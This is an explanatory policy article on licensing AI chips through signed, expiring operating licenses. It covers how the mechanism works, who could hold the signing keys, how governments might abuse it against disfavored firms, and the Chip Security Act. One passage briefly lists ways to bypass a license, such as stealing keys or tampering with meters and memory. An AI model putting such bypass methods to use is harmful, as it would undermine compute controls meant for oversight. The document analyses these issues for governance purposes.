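# National authority over AI chip licenses and its use against disfavored firms

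## How a chip operating license works and who could hold the keys

An operating license for an AI chip is a signed digital permission that expires. If a chip is designed to require a license, it stops or drops to reduced capacity when its license expires without being renewed. Researchers have proposed using such licenses to enforce US export controls on advanced chips, or a possible international agreement to limit the training of dangerous AI systems. Either use needs a licensing authority that holds the secret signing keys and decides which chips keep running.

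That authority might be the government of the territory where the chips are located. A system intended to restrain dangerous AI projects would then also let that government cut off computing power to a company with ties to the opposition, an independent news organization, or a region it distrusts. Some proposals would trust national governments with the keys, while others would give them to an international body or divide them among several states. Another approach would build the same rules into every chip so that nobody can single out an owner. Some critics would give no one the power to stop a chip remotely.

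### Why AI agreements would act on chips

Training an advanced AI system takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computation. Data and algorithms can easily be copied and sent around the world, but chips are physical objects, so whoever controls the supply can keep them from a buyer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason for governing AI through its hardware. The paper adds that the supply chain depends on a few companies: Nvidia designs most of the relevant chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds machines needed to make them. High-end AI chips for data centers also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could target them without affecting phones, cars and office computers.

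Computation can also be counted. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this alongside the visibility of large data centers and the possibility of restricting access to chips. The European Union's AI Act already applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a treaty could set a limit in the same unit. Without hardware enforcement, such a limit would depend on developers reporting their totals truthfully, so some researchers want the chip itself to count operations and stop at the limit.

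The concentration of supply could also make licensing easier to abuse. If the few leading designers all built license checks into their products, an owner who was denied a license would have few other places to buy chips.

### From request to refusal

A detailed public design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, who calls the mechanism offline licensing. It relies on a standard tool of cryptography, a pair of linked keys. The private key produces signatures and stays secret. The public key only checks signatures, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. A license then passes through these steps:

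1. Each chip has a unique device ID that is very hard to alter. Its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, contains the licensing authority's public key. The chip will not start with firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, so an owner cannot substitute a public key of their own.
2. The owner reads out the device IDs and sends them to the authority, through a web portal or even by email. The application may also have to state who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
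3. If the authority approves, it writes a small file for each chip, containing the device ID, an allowance of use and a license number. It signs the file with its private key.
4. The owner loads the file. The chip compares the device ID with its own, checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before, rejects nonsensical allowances, and verifies the signature.
5. The chip records the license number, adds the allowance to an internal meter and runs normally while the meter counts down.
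6. At zero the chip halts and looks in its memory for another license. If it finds none, it issues an error message and does no computation until a valid one arrives.

A refusal just means that the third step doesn't happen. The authority sends no order or inspector. The owner can't tell a deliberate refusal from a backlog or a lost email until the authority explains itself.

Remote disablement could in principle work the other way round, with a chip that runs until it receives a "stop" signal. But the signal has to travel through equipment the owner controls, so an unwilling owner can filter it out, unplug the cable, or run the chips in a building with no outside connection. With non-renewal, the chip halts by default, and the owner would have to forge a signature to keep it running. Non-renewal is the only off-switch that stays reliable when the owner resists, and it works on chips that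 are never connected to the internet.

A chip operating license is only as reliable as the rest of the design. Petrie lists ways to bypass it: stealing the authority's private key, rewriting the memory that records used licenses, tampering with the meter, or disabling the part that halts the chip. Owners could also hoard licenses in case approvals stop. To counter hoarding, he proposes that the authority require proof, signed by the chip, that earlier licenses have gone into use before it issues more.

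Non-renewal is also slow, since a chip keeps running until its current license runs out. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in one-time fuses on the chip, of which perhaps tens or hundreds are free. If each license burned one fuse and a chip had 100 available, five years of service would require licenses of about 18 days each, and an authority that decided not to renew could wait up to that long for the chip to stop. A power cut could shorten the wait, because in this minimal design the unused part of a license disappears when the chip loses power, and the owner must load a new one. A government with influence over the local grid could therefore force an early expiry, at least against an owner with no spare licenses in store.

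### Limits by time and by computation

The allowance in a license can take several forms. A time-limited license expires on a set date, however much the chip has been used. This limit is easy to write into a regulation, but the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. O'Gara and colleagues examine real-time clocks and a secure power source, among other components.

A license limited by computation ends after a set number of operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. At that rate, a license for 10^21 operations would last about 11.7 days. Real workloads rarely run that fast, and at 40% of the full rate the license would last about 29 days. An owner who expected to be refused a new license could make the remaining operations last for months by using the chip less. Training a model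 at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would use up 10,000 such licenses.

Petrie chooses a measure in between, the clock cycle, which is the basic tick that paces a chip's work. His example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last 11.6 days at an illustrative rate of a billion cycles a second. He prefers cycles because they closely track time in use, every AI chip can already count them, and his design only has to switch chips on or off, not distinguish between kinds of work.

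A license can run out after a set time or a set amount of computation, and the choice changes how a denial would affect the chip's owner. With a time limit, the authority knows the date on which the chip will stop. With a computation limit, the owner can delay that date to some extent by running the chip more slowly.

### Who could hold the keys

Key custody is the arrangement that decides who holds the signing keys and how many holders must act together. There are five main candidates.

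- The manufacturer could issue licenses itself. Petrie advises against it, because a company might approve applications to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. He would let manufacturers distribute licenses that a regulator has approved.
- The exporting state could license chips that its companies sell abroad. Petrie's design fits this case most directly, since he wrote it with US export controls in mind.
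- The host government could license every covered chip on its own territory, including those of its own citizens and companies.
- An international body could do the same for all the states in an agreement.
- Several authorities could hold keys jointly, so that a license needs the signatures of a quorum, a minimum number of them. Petrie mentions two-thirds as an example. He offers this as protection against a stolen key, though it would also stand in the way of one key holder acting out of spite.

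These roles can overlap. The United States is an exporting state for a data center in Malaysia and a host government for one in Texas.

The manufacturer's firmware-signing key also matters, whoever holds the licensing keys. The manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the public key the chip uses to check every license. Petrie warns that anyone with the signing key could make altered firmware pass as genuine. Altered firmware could recognize a different licensing authority or none. An agreement on who holds the licensing keys would therefore be incomplete if it left the firmware key with one company, under one country's laws.

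Selective denial means refusing licenses to particular owners or places for reasons unrelated to the treaty's purpose. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size. An authority that stops renewing licenses for a company caught in a forbidden run is enforcing the treaty. Doing so because the company's founder funds an opposition newspaper is selective denial. The chips behave the same way in both cases, and the authority can give the same official reason.

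The device ID makes it technically possible for the authority to treat chip owners differently. Petrie includes it so that an owner can't load one license onto thousands of chips. But the result is a device-specific license, valid for one identified chip, so the authority can single out an owner if it has the signing key and a list matching chips to owners and locations. The application form could supply that list. Some designers would avoid the problem with a uniform ruleset, which applies equally to every covered chip, or reduce it with a baseline ruleset of computation that a chip always permits, even after its license expires.

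A license applies to a chip's owner, but many organizations own no chips and instead rent computing power from cloud companies. Petrie observes that large companies own most AI chips. To cut off a small news site, a government would therefore usually have to threaten the site's cloud provider with the loss of its licenses.

### What engineers have built so far

Designs exist for license checks on AI chips. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a rough firmware version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one six, and that it could be deployed within a year, including on chips already sold. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has the security features he considers essential, such as firmware signature checks and a block on reverting to older versions. It is unclear whether the chip has enough secure memory left to record used licenses. Petrie presents all this as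 a best guess. He says firmware alone would not withstand physical attacks, and he expects a more secure hardware version to take two to four years.

Ansari is more cautious in a survey that sorts 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Ansari grades on-chip metering, which a computation-limited license needs to count operations, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari also places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms, citing an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the chips in use. The H100 already contains counters that track operations, but they are designed for finding faults and firmware can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against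 an owner who wants to cheat.

One of the more secure designs in the survey, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors everything that passes in and out of the AI chip and can enforce rules on it. Similar hardware could be limited to verification, so that it could prove facts about the chip's use, such as how many operations it has performed, but could not stop the chip.

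The two timetables differ partly because the chips must resist different opponents. An agreement between rival powers requires chips that can resist a state with its own laboratories, or that at least show reliable signs of tampering, which is the standard Ansari recommends. Chips used against a domestic publisher need to resist only that publisher, and Petrie's simple firmware might well be enough. However, Petrie's main reassurance is that physical attacks are hard to repeat across thousands of chips, and a small owner would have only a few to break. It seems possible, then, that licensing could become usable against domestic owners years before it was good enough to hold two great powers to a treaty.

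### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The technology now on the market reports where chips are but cannot switch them off. Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the owner's servers reads data from the chips, without changing anything, and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine.

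Customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool until late 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool now covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group CSET that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to find a building but enough to tell most provinces apart.

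Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. His August 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required exported chips to carry a mechanism that permits location verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 is looser. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) describes its mechanisms as "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". The main deadline also moved from 180 days after enactment to a year, a change that *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes.

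*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill, contains a fuller text of the measure. It would have the Secretary of Commerce require, within a year, that every covered chip sent to a foreign country have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted it. The options include periodic audits, attestations by a trusted company, and "ping-based" checks, in which a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than about 150 kilometers away.

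The amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording removes any duty to require a kill switch but does not forbid one, and a neighboring clause preserves any other enforcement powers the department has. The same list of exclusions covers chips inside the United States, so the amendment would give the federal government no new power over American owners.

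Two other provisions are relevant to selective denial, even though the measure concerns smuggling. The Secretary could vary the required mechanisms by region "and by party", and could keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. A licensing authority would need such a record to treat owners differently. Rehman, who supports the bill and disclaims legal expertise, wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

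The Act was close to passage at the start of December 2026 but was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the last congressional leader whose consent the Act needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the final defense bill. They also said the text had changed very little, but Congress had not released it. In March, the chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told a sponsor of the bill that it could meet them, the lawmaker said in an interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

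Location checks and licenses would be more powerful together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could show where smuggled chips have ended up and allow someone to deactivate those in countries under export controls. A host government with both tools could also deactivate chips in one of its own provinces. With location data alone, it would have to send officials to the building to shut them down.

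No treaty yet gives any national or international authority the power to license AI chips. In April 2026 Ansari described international proposals for governing computation as conceptual or in early negotiation. The proposals include an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine chip registries, caps on computation and offline licensing.

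## The case for licensing by national governments

If a treaty made AI chips depend on licenses, the host government would be the conventional licensing authority. Treaties usually bind states, and each state then regulates its own companies through its own law. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for hard international limits on AI computation and notes that no global body has to enforce them because "sovereign nations could enforce agreed-upon rules, as in many treaties."

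National governments are also easier to hold to account than the alternatives. A company that loses its license can sue the authority at home, under a constitution that may protect its property and speech. Voters can remove a government that abuses its licensing power. Neither courts nor voters in the company's country could hold a foreign ministry to account for switching off the same chips.

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever held the off-switch would have leverage over every country that depended on the chips, and many states would find that unacceptable. According to Ansari, arrangements that divide the authority among several jurisdictions exist only as concepts. Under national licensing, each state would control only the chips on its own territory, which avoids most of the problem and could make states more willing to sign an agreement.

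Holding every licensing key protects a host government from foreign restrictions on its chips only if the chips themselves are trustworthy. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a world of two rival blocs in which one designs the security processors for the other. They warn that deliberate flaws in the license mechanism might let the designing bloc restrict its rival's chips.

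### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how national implementation works. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty, but national governments handle most of the regulation of industry. According to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), Article VII requires each member state to write the treaty's prohibitions into national law and to designate or establish a National Authority to liaise with OPCW and other members. Each state must also tell OPCW what legal measures it has taken.

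Many toxic chemicals, like AI chips, have legitimate industrial uses, so banning chemical weapons isn't enough. *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from the treaty-verification group VERTIC, explains that Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires states to ensure that people under their jurisdiction use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes. States must therefore regulate and oversee the companies that handle these chemicals.

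India's act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention creates a national authority and sets out its powers, then covers the registration of producers and users, inspection, search and seizure, and penalties, according to the chapter list published by that authority, NACWC. A document on the legal database Indian Kanoon describes the need to collect data continuously from industrial units scattered across the country. A national agency is better placed to do that than a small international staff. Canada's implementing act also has a National Authority, and one of its sections makes the act binding on the Crown. A chip licensing law would need a similar clause, because a government laboratory or the armed forces might be running the forbidden training.

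A national chip authority could follow the same pattern, registering data centers, issuing licenses and reporting to a treaty body. But the comparison is weakest for selective denial. To enforce a chemical ban against a company, a government has to act visibly, such as by sending inspectors or seizing a stockpile. If it prosecutes, the company normally gets a hearing before the penalty. A chip authority only has to let a license lapse, and any hearing comes after the chips have stopped working.

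The convention's international checks would not fill this gap. The Indian document mentions routine inspections of declared facilities and challenge inspections at short notice. These are meant to find forbidden activity, so they mainly catch states that enforce too little. An inspector looking for illegal training runs would have no particular reason to ask why a lawful data center had shut down.

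### Conduct that a chip cannot detect

There is also a technical reason to involve an authority with discretion. FlexHEG hardware could count operations, check which data went into a training run and block a run that exceeded a limit. It could not reliably identify malicious use, which usually depends on what someone does with the result of a computation. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation could be the same whether the system's owner wanted to repair them or an attacker wanted to break in. Aarne and Petrie also think a chip would have difficulty detecting that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

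*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the same series, adds that the hardware cannot verify who benefits from a workload. A developer could also evade the limit by training several networks separately, each below it, and combining them as specialists within one larger system. No single run would reveal the combined system. A regulator who required developers to report basic facts about their training might notice a suspicious number of similar runs at the same time.

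The report therefore treats operating licenses as a way to act against a particular owner for conduct that the hardware cannot detect. A regulator might license very large training runs only for developers who had passed an audit, and refuse renewal to one who later broke the rules. The requirement could apply only to those runs, so that ordinary work would not need a license. If a chip needs a license for any use at all, the regulator could stop it from working entirely by withholding the license.

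This is a good argument for having a regulator judge conduct, but a weaker one for letting that regulator shut off the chips. Once a regulator has concluded that a company misused its chips, the host government can fine the company, prosecute it or send police to the data center. Refusing a license adds most when the police can't reach the chips because someone has hidden them or taken them abroad. Discretion also creates a risk of political bias, because a regulator who may consider an owner's purposes and connections can also consider its politics.

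### Missing chips

Licenses could also help states trust each other when chips go missing. If two rival powers agreed to limit AI training and relied on verification-only systems to prove compliance, some chips would still go missing through theft or bad records. A government that wanted to cheat could move chips to a secret data center and report them lost. Its rival could not easily tell a real loss from a staged one, and might abandon the agreement. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem".

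How much missing chips matter depends on the computing limit. If a country with a million H100s reported 1% of them missing, those 10,000 chips, running at 40% of their full rate, could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 29 days. They would need about eight years to reach 10^27, the cap Aguirre proposes.

With operating licenses, the host government could give its rival the device IDs of the lost chips and stop renewing their licenses. The chips, wherever they were, would stop working once their current licenses and any hoarded spares ran out. It would then matter much less whether the loss was genuine. This requires device-specific licenses, which also make selective denial possible.

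A government would have difficulty proving that it had refused a license. It can show a license it has signed, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that proving the absence of one is technically harder. This is a serious problem if the host government alone holds the key. It could sign a license on an offline computer and carry the file to the secret site on a memory stick, and its rival would see no sign of it.

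To rule that out, the chips might have to accept only licenses that appear in a record open to other states, or that also carry a foreign signature. Either way, the host government would give up some control. So the missing-chips argument supports licensing individual chips, but it is hard to reconcile with national governments alone holding the keys.

A shared record might also benefit domestic owners. If other states could see which licenses a government had issued, they could tell which registered chips it had stopped licensing, including those of a company that had broken no rule. They would not learn the reason for the refusal.

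### What the published proposals recommend

Few proposals clearly give the host government control over chip licenses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that a regulator periodically renew each chip's authorization while the chip's producer administers the system. It adds that remote enforcement has significant downsides and may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. O'Gara and colleagues would accept licensing where either national regulation or corporate policy authorizes it.

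Aguirre describes a sequence that begins in the United States. The executive would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 operations, and would urge other countries to follow. Within about a year, US rules would require companies to register runs above 10^25 operations and chip makers to build in hardware controls. A tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 operations a second, very roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's use.

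The United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip manufacturing would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Data center operators would report to both their national agency and the international one. Later, the hardware would report directly to the international agency. That agency would set the limits in discussion with member states and could raise or lower them, but each member's own law would give them legal force.

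Governments would write the rules in this sequence, though they would not necessarily hold the keys. Aguirre says the company selling the chips would be the governor by default, but he allows for other models, including one that requires signatures from several governors. He concedes that within a country the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", since the government would have so much control over how people use computing power. He considers this much safer than a merger between governments and the major AI companies that would nationalize the most powerful software.

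*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that a central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, control licensing. The authority would set computation quotas and could grant or deny renewals based on current risk, an operator's legal status or its compliance with safety protocols. Approvals could be automatic under normal conditions. Grounds for refusal would include moving a chip to a prohibited country and a link to "a disallowed actor". The paper's discussion of licensing doesn't define a disallowed actor or explain who would compile the list. A national regulator could add an opposition-linked firm on its own, whereas members of a treaty body would presumably have to agree on the names.

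Aarne and Petrie come closest to pure host-government licensing. They describe a chip that needs a device-specific license from the government of the jurisdiction where its owner is meant to use it. They mention this as a possibility without recommending it outright. They think it could help against proliferation and malicious use, but would also give the government substantially more power over individual users, which the government could abuse.

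The proposed remedies are partly legal. States could commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and could add protections to national laws or even constitutions, though the proposal does not specify what those protections should contain. The proposal would also limit enforcement hardware to specialized AI chips and keep it out of personal communication devices.

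### Safeguards in domestic law

The obvious objection to national licensing is that the authority would have unchecked discretion, and governments have abused other licensing powers, such as those over broadcasting. A supporter could answer that the law could limit this discretion by requiring the authority to renew licenses by default, give written reasons for a refusal, obtain a court order before the refusal takes effect, and let the owner keep operating during an appeal.

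Renewal by default would build on the automatic approvals that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest. A statute could require the authority to renew every license on time unless it had opened a case against the owner. Software could sign the renewals, so an official would have to intervene to stop one and could no longer just neglect an application. This is a real gain where courts are independent, because each refusal could be traced to a known person and date, and a judge could order the authority to sign. Where the government controls the courts, the statute changes little, because the chip still halts without a signature and nobody can make the authority provide one.

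Written reasons would let a judge compare the authority's explanation with its treatment of other owners. If the authority refuses one cloud company over late paperwork but renews licenses for ten others with the same fault, the company has evidence of discrimination. But even independent judges tend to be cautious when a government cites national security, and an alleged link to a disallowed actor might rest on secret intelligence. In a country without independent courts, a written refusal could be useful to journalists, foreign governments or a later administration. The refusal would not restart the chips, however, and it might help the government by putting a respectable pretext on record.

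Aguirre offers a partial model for the court order. He wants legislation that would let a judge halt AI activities that endanger the public. The government or another party would have to bring a case, and the chips would keep running until a judge ruled against the owner. Under licensing, by contrast, the chips stop unless the authority signs a license. A law can forbid the authority to refuse without a court order, but the chip cannot enforce that law, because the authority can refuse by not signing. Requiring signatures from both the ministry and a court would leave the owner worse off, since either could stop the chips by withholding its signature.

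It would help more to accept a license signed by either the ministry or a judge with a separate key. The judge could then keep an owner's chips running after the ministry had refused. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement among major states, and it could be adapted to one country. However, a single corrupt or careless key holder could license a forbidden project. And if the government can dismiss judges at will, it effectively controls both keys.

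Being allowed to keep operating during an appeal may matter most to a small company, which could otherwise go bankrupt before it won. But it also lets guilty owners keep computing, which weakens the treaty more when their clusters are larger. At 40% of their full rate, 1,000 H100s would take about 80 years to reach 10^27 operations, while 200,000 would take a little under five months, quite possibly less time than the appeal. An independent court could let small owners continue automatically and decide within days whether owners of the largest clusters may do so.

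That solution works for limits on training but not for misuse of an existing model. Someone using a stolen model to attack computer networks would need far fewer chips than training requires, and could do the damage in the first week of an appeal. Misuse is one of the main reasons to give an authority discretion, so any statute would probably include an emergency power to refuse a license at once. A government with bad motives would be likely to use that power.

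Where courts offer no protection, licenses issued in advance could still give the owner some time, because the owner would already have the files. Ten licenses of about 18 days each would cover a six-month appeal. But Petrie's measure against hoarding is meant to prevent such a reserve, and a hostile authority could also stop replenishing it before moving against the owner. In Petrie's minimal design, ten power cuts would erase all ten licenses. Six months might be enough for a publisher to move its work abroad, but a region that depends on local data centers would have fewer options.

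These safeguards would therefore protect owners better in some treaty countries than in others. Aguirre's agreement starts with the United States and China and invites other countries to join, and every member would have to accept the same chips, whatever the state of its courts. A treaty could require every member to adopt the four rules, but a government that controls its judges could adopt the rules and then ignore them.

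Organizations that rent computing power would be exposed even in countries with independent courts. An official might quietly tell a cloud company that its next license renewal would go more smoothly if it dropped a certain customer. If the company complied, the authority would not have refused anyone a license, so it would owe no written reasons and the customer would have no refusal to appeal. The customer could still ask a court to find that the official had acted unlawfully, but would first have to prove that the conversation took place.

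## The case for international or shared keys

Safeguards in domestic law protect a chip owner only if someone inside the country can make the licensing authority obey them. If an international body held the keys, or several states shared them, protection would not depend on domestic enforcement. A government that wanted to punish a cloud company for hosting an opposition newspaper would have to persuade foreign officials to refuse the license too. Most of those officials would have no quarrel with the newspaper, and the government could not fire them for approving the license.

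Shared keys would also weaken quiet threats to a cloud company over its next license renewal, because the official making them would no longer control renewals alone. The host government could still raid the company or cut its power, but those actions are harder to pass off as a processing delay.

Rival states want a share of the keys for a different reason. If every license also needed a foreign signature, a host could not secretly keep licensing chips it had reported as lost.

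These two aims conflict. Protecting owners from a hostile host means making a license easy to obtain, so that someone else will sign if the host won't, but a license must be hard to obtain to protect the treaty from a cheating host. "Shared keys" can describe either arrangement, depending on how many signatures the chip requires.

### How many refusals it takes to deny a license

Suppose n authorities each hold a key, and a chip accepts a license only if it is signed by at least t of them. A license is denied when fewer than t holders will sign, so denial takes n − t + 1 refusals. That means all n holders must refuse if one signature is enough, but a single holder can deny the license if all n must sign.

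An invented example shows how much the number of required signatures matters. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of how real governments would behave. Five authorities hold keys, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate applicant and a 20% chance of wrongly signing for a dangerous one. If one signature is enough, a legitimate applicant is denied only when all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If all five must sign, the probability of a wrongful denial is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

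| Signatures required | Refusals needed to deny | Legitimate applicant denied | Dangerous applicant approved | Legitimate applicant denied if the host is set on refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67% | 26% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 18% |
| 4 | 2 | 26% | 0.67% | 59% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 0.03% | 100% |

The two error rates move in opposite directions as the number of required signatures rises, and they are equal at three only because the example uses 20% for both. The last column assumes that the host government is one of the five holders and has already decided to refuse, which is the case that matters for selective denial. A three-signature rule then denies the applicant about three times as often as it does when refusals are random.

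An owner would also need repeated approvals, since licenses of about 18 days would mean some 20 applications a year. If each application independently had a 5.8% chance of being wrongly refused, the owner would have about a 70% chance of at least one wrongful refusal within the year. The real figure should be lower, because a key holder who signed last month would probably sign again. But repeated applications also give a dangerous applicant more chances, and a single wrongful approval would let it run the chips for 18 days.

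The least realistic assumption is that the holders decide independently. A host that wants a cloud company shut down could offer another government a trade concession in return for a refusal, or two governments could agree to refuse each other's dissidents. The favor would take little effort, because the ally could simply leave an application unanswered. Refusals would therefore cluster in the political cases where an owner most needs an independent decision. If three of the five holders always voted together, a three-signature rule would protect the applicant no better than a single holder, and the chance of wrongful denial would rise from 5.8% to 20%.

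If a host is prepared to trade favors, the number of allies it needs is a more useful measure. When a license requires signatures from t of the n key holders, a host with one key needs n − t others to join it in refusing a license, and t − 1 others to sign with it to license a forbidden project. With five holders and three required signatures, it needs two allies for either purpose.

The number of allies a host needs to deny a license and the number it needs to cheat always add up to n − 1, where n is the number of key holders. For a given n, requiring more signatures therefore protects the treaty better but chip owners less, and requiring fewer does the opposite. Adding key holders can strengthen both protections. With nine holders and five required signatures, a host would need four allies to deny a license and four to cheat, but five governments instead of three would have to process every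 application on time.

### When the host's signature is compulsory

So far the host's key has counted the same as any other. States worried about their sovereignty would probably ask for more, such as a rule that every license must carry the host's signature plus a number of foreign ones. That rule would let the host block any license alone, however many others sign. In the example, a host set on refusing would succeed 100% of the time in every row of the table.

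Foreign co-signers would still stop the host from secretly licensing its own missing chips, so this arrangement could satisfy rival states and look international without protecting an opposition-linked firm. The firm would be slightly worse off than under national licensing, because foreign governments could also refuse it a license.

A treaty could create the same veto without requiring the host's signature. It might let owners apply only through a national agency, or require a domestic permit before the foreign holders consider an application. It might also rely on the host to supply the list of device IDs and their owners. If the foreign holders will not sign for a chip missing from the list, the host can deny a license by leaving the chip off. To avoid this, owners would need a way to apply directly to the foreign holders.

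Leaving the host without a key would remove its formal veto, but few governments would welcome that. A foreign key holder might refuse licenses to a whole country in a trade dispute, which a government has good reason to fear more than it fears its own ministry. Low thresholds also reduce this risk, because if any one of several rival powers can license a country's chips, none of them can block its licenses alone.

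### A license from any of several major states

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a license that any one of several governments could issue, and another that all or a majority of them would have to sign, "to ensure international accountability". The second makes governments accountable to each other for what they permit, but much less so for what they refuse.

Aarne and Petrie choose the first version when they discuss abuse of power. Any one of a set of major states could keep a chip running with its signature, so all of them would have to agree to disable it. By the arithmetic above, this is the strongest protection that shared licensing can offer an owner.

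Shared keys would work best for an owner supported by a major state, but relying on that support could create problems. If a publisher's cloud company lost its domestic license and survived on one from a rival power, its own government could present each renewal as proof that the company serves foreign interests. The rival power could also ask for something in return, since the company would need another renewal within weeks. Automatic renewal by all the other key holders would reduce both problems, because the company would not depend on any one of them.

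The arrangement has a more basic weakness as a treaty mechanism, because any state with a key could license its own projects, including forbidden ones. A license that needs only one signature therefore cannot restrain the states that hold the keys. It is useful mainly against actors that none of those states wants to help, such as a terrorist group with stolen chips.

Different activities could have different approval thresholds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the hardware could require several states to approve certain steps in AI development, such as a large new training run. A treaty might combine this with ordinary operating licenses that any one state could issue. A host would then find it very hard to switch off a news organization's servers, and a cheating state would need its rivals' consent to train a powerful model. States could still block training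 by an AI company with opposition ties, but this would affect far fewer organizations than control over all computing.

Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing through some form of operating license. They discuss it as a way to keep one state from racing far ahead in AI. They do not expect blocs to use this veto regularly, but it would give a state that had fallen behind some leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. A company in one of these countries would then face several governments that could each stop its chips for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

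The same choice arises with location checks. If a chip runs only after a landmark server confirms where it is, whoever controls the server can stop the chip by ignoring its messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests letting chips trust landmark servers belonging to several states, so that no single state could disable a chip this way. But a landmark has to be fairly close to the chip for the check to be useful. In a large country, the foreign servers might have to be inside its borders, where the host government could unplug them.

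### Unanimous rules and expiring firmware

Aarne and Petrie propose a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, who would all have to sign any change to the general rules that FlexHEG firmware would enforce. Manufacturers would install the approvers' public keys when they assemble the chips. Smaller states could act together as a single approver.

Requiring unanimous approval for rule changes protects chip owners, because a rule change will often permit a new restriction and any approver can block it. The same requirement for licenses would make it easier to deny owners computation, since any approver could refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that unanimity can also reduce safety, because the approver least worried about a risk can block any rule against it. Adding approvers makes such a block more likely and slows decisions.

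Aarne and Petrie also consider voting, in which a rule change would need a majority or supermajority. States could have different numbers of votes, and even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate some. But other states could combine against one that lacks the votes to block them, for instance by slowing down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that country. They put the number of votes needed to block a change at n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass it. The correct number is n − k + 1. If a change needs three of five votes, a state with two votes can't block it, because the other three are enough to pass it.

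Expiring firmware blurs the difference between rules and licenses. To make owners install new rules, each update would work only for a limited time, such as three months, or perhaps one month for the earliest versions. A chip without a valid update would lock down, or fall back on a baseline ruleset if it had one. Because updates would need unanimous approval, any one state could stop every chip in the system by refusing to sign the next update, unless some further provision prevented it.

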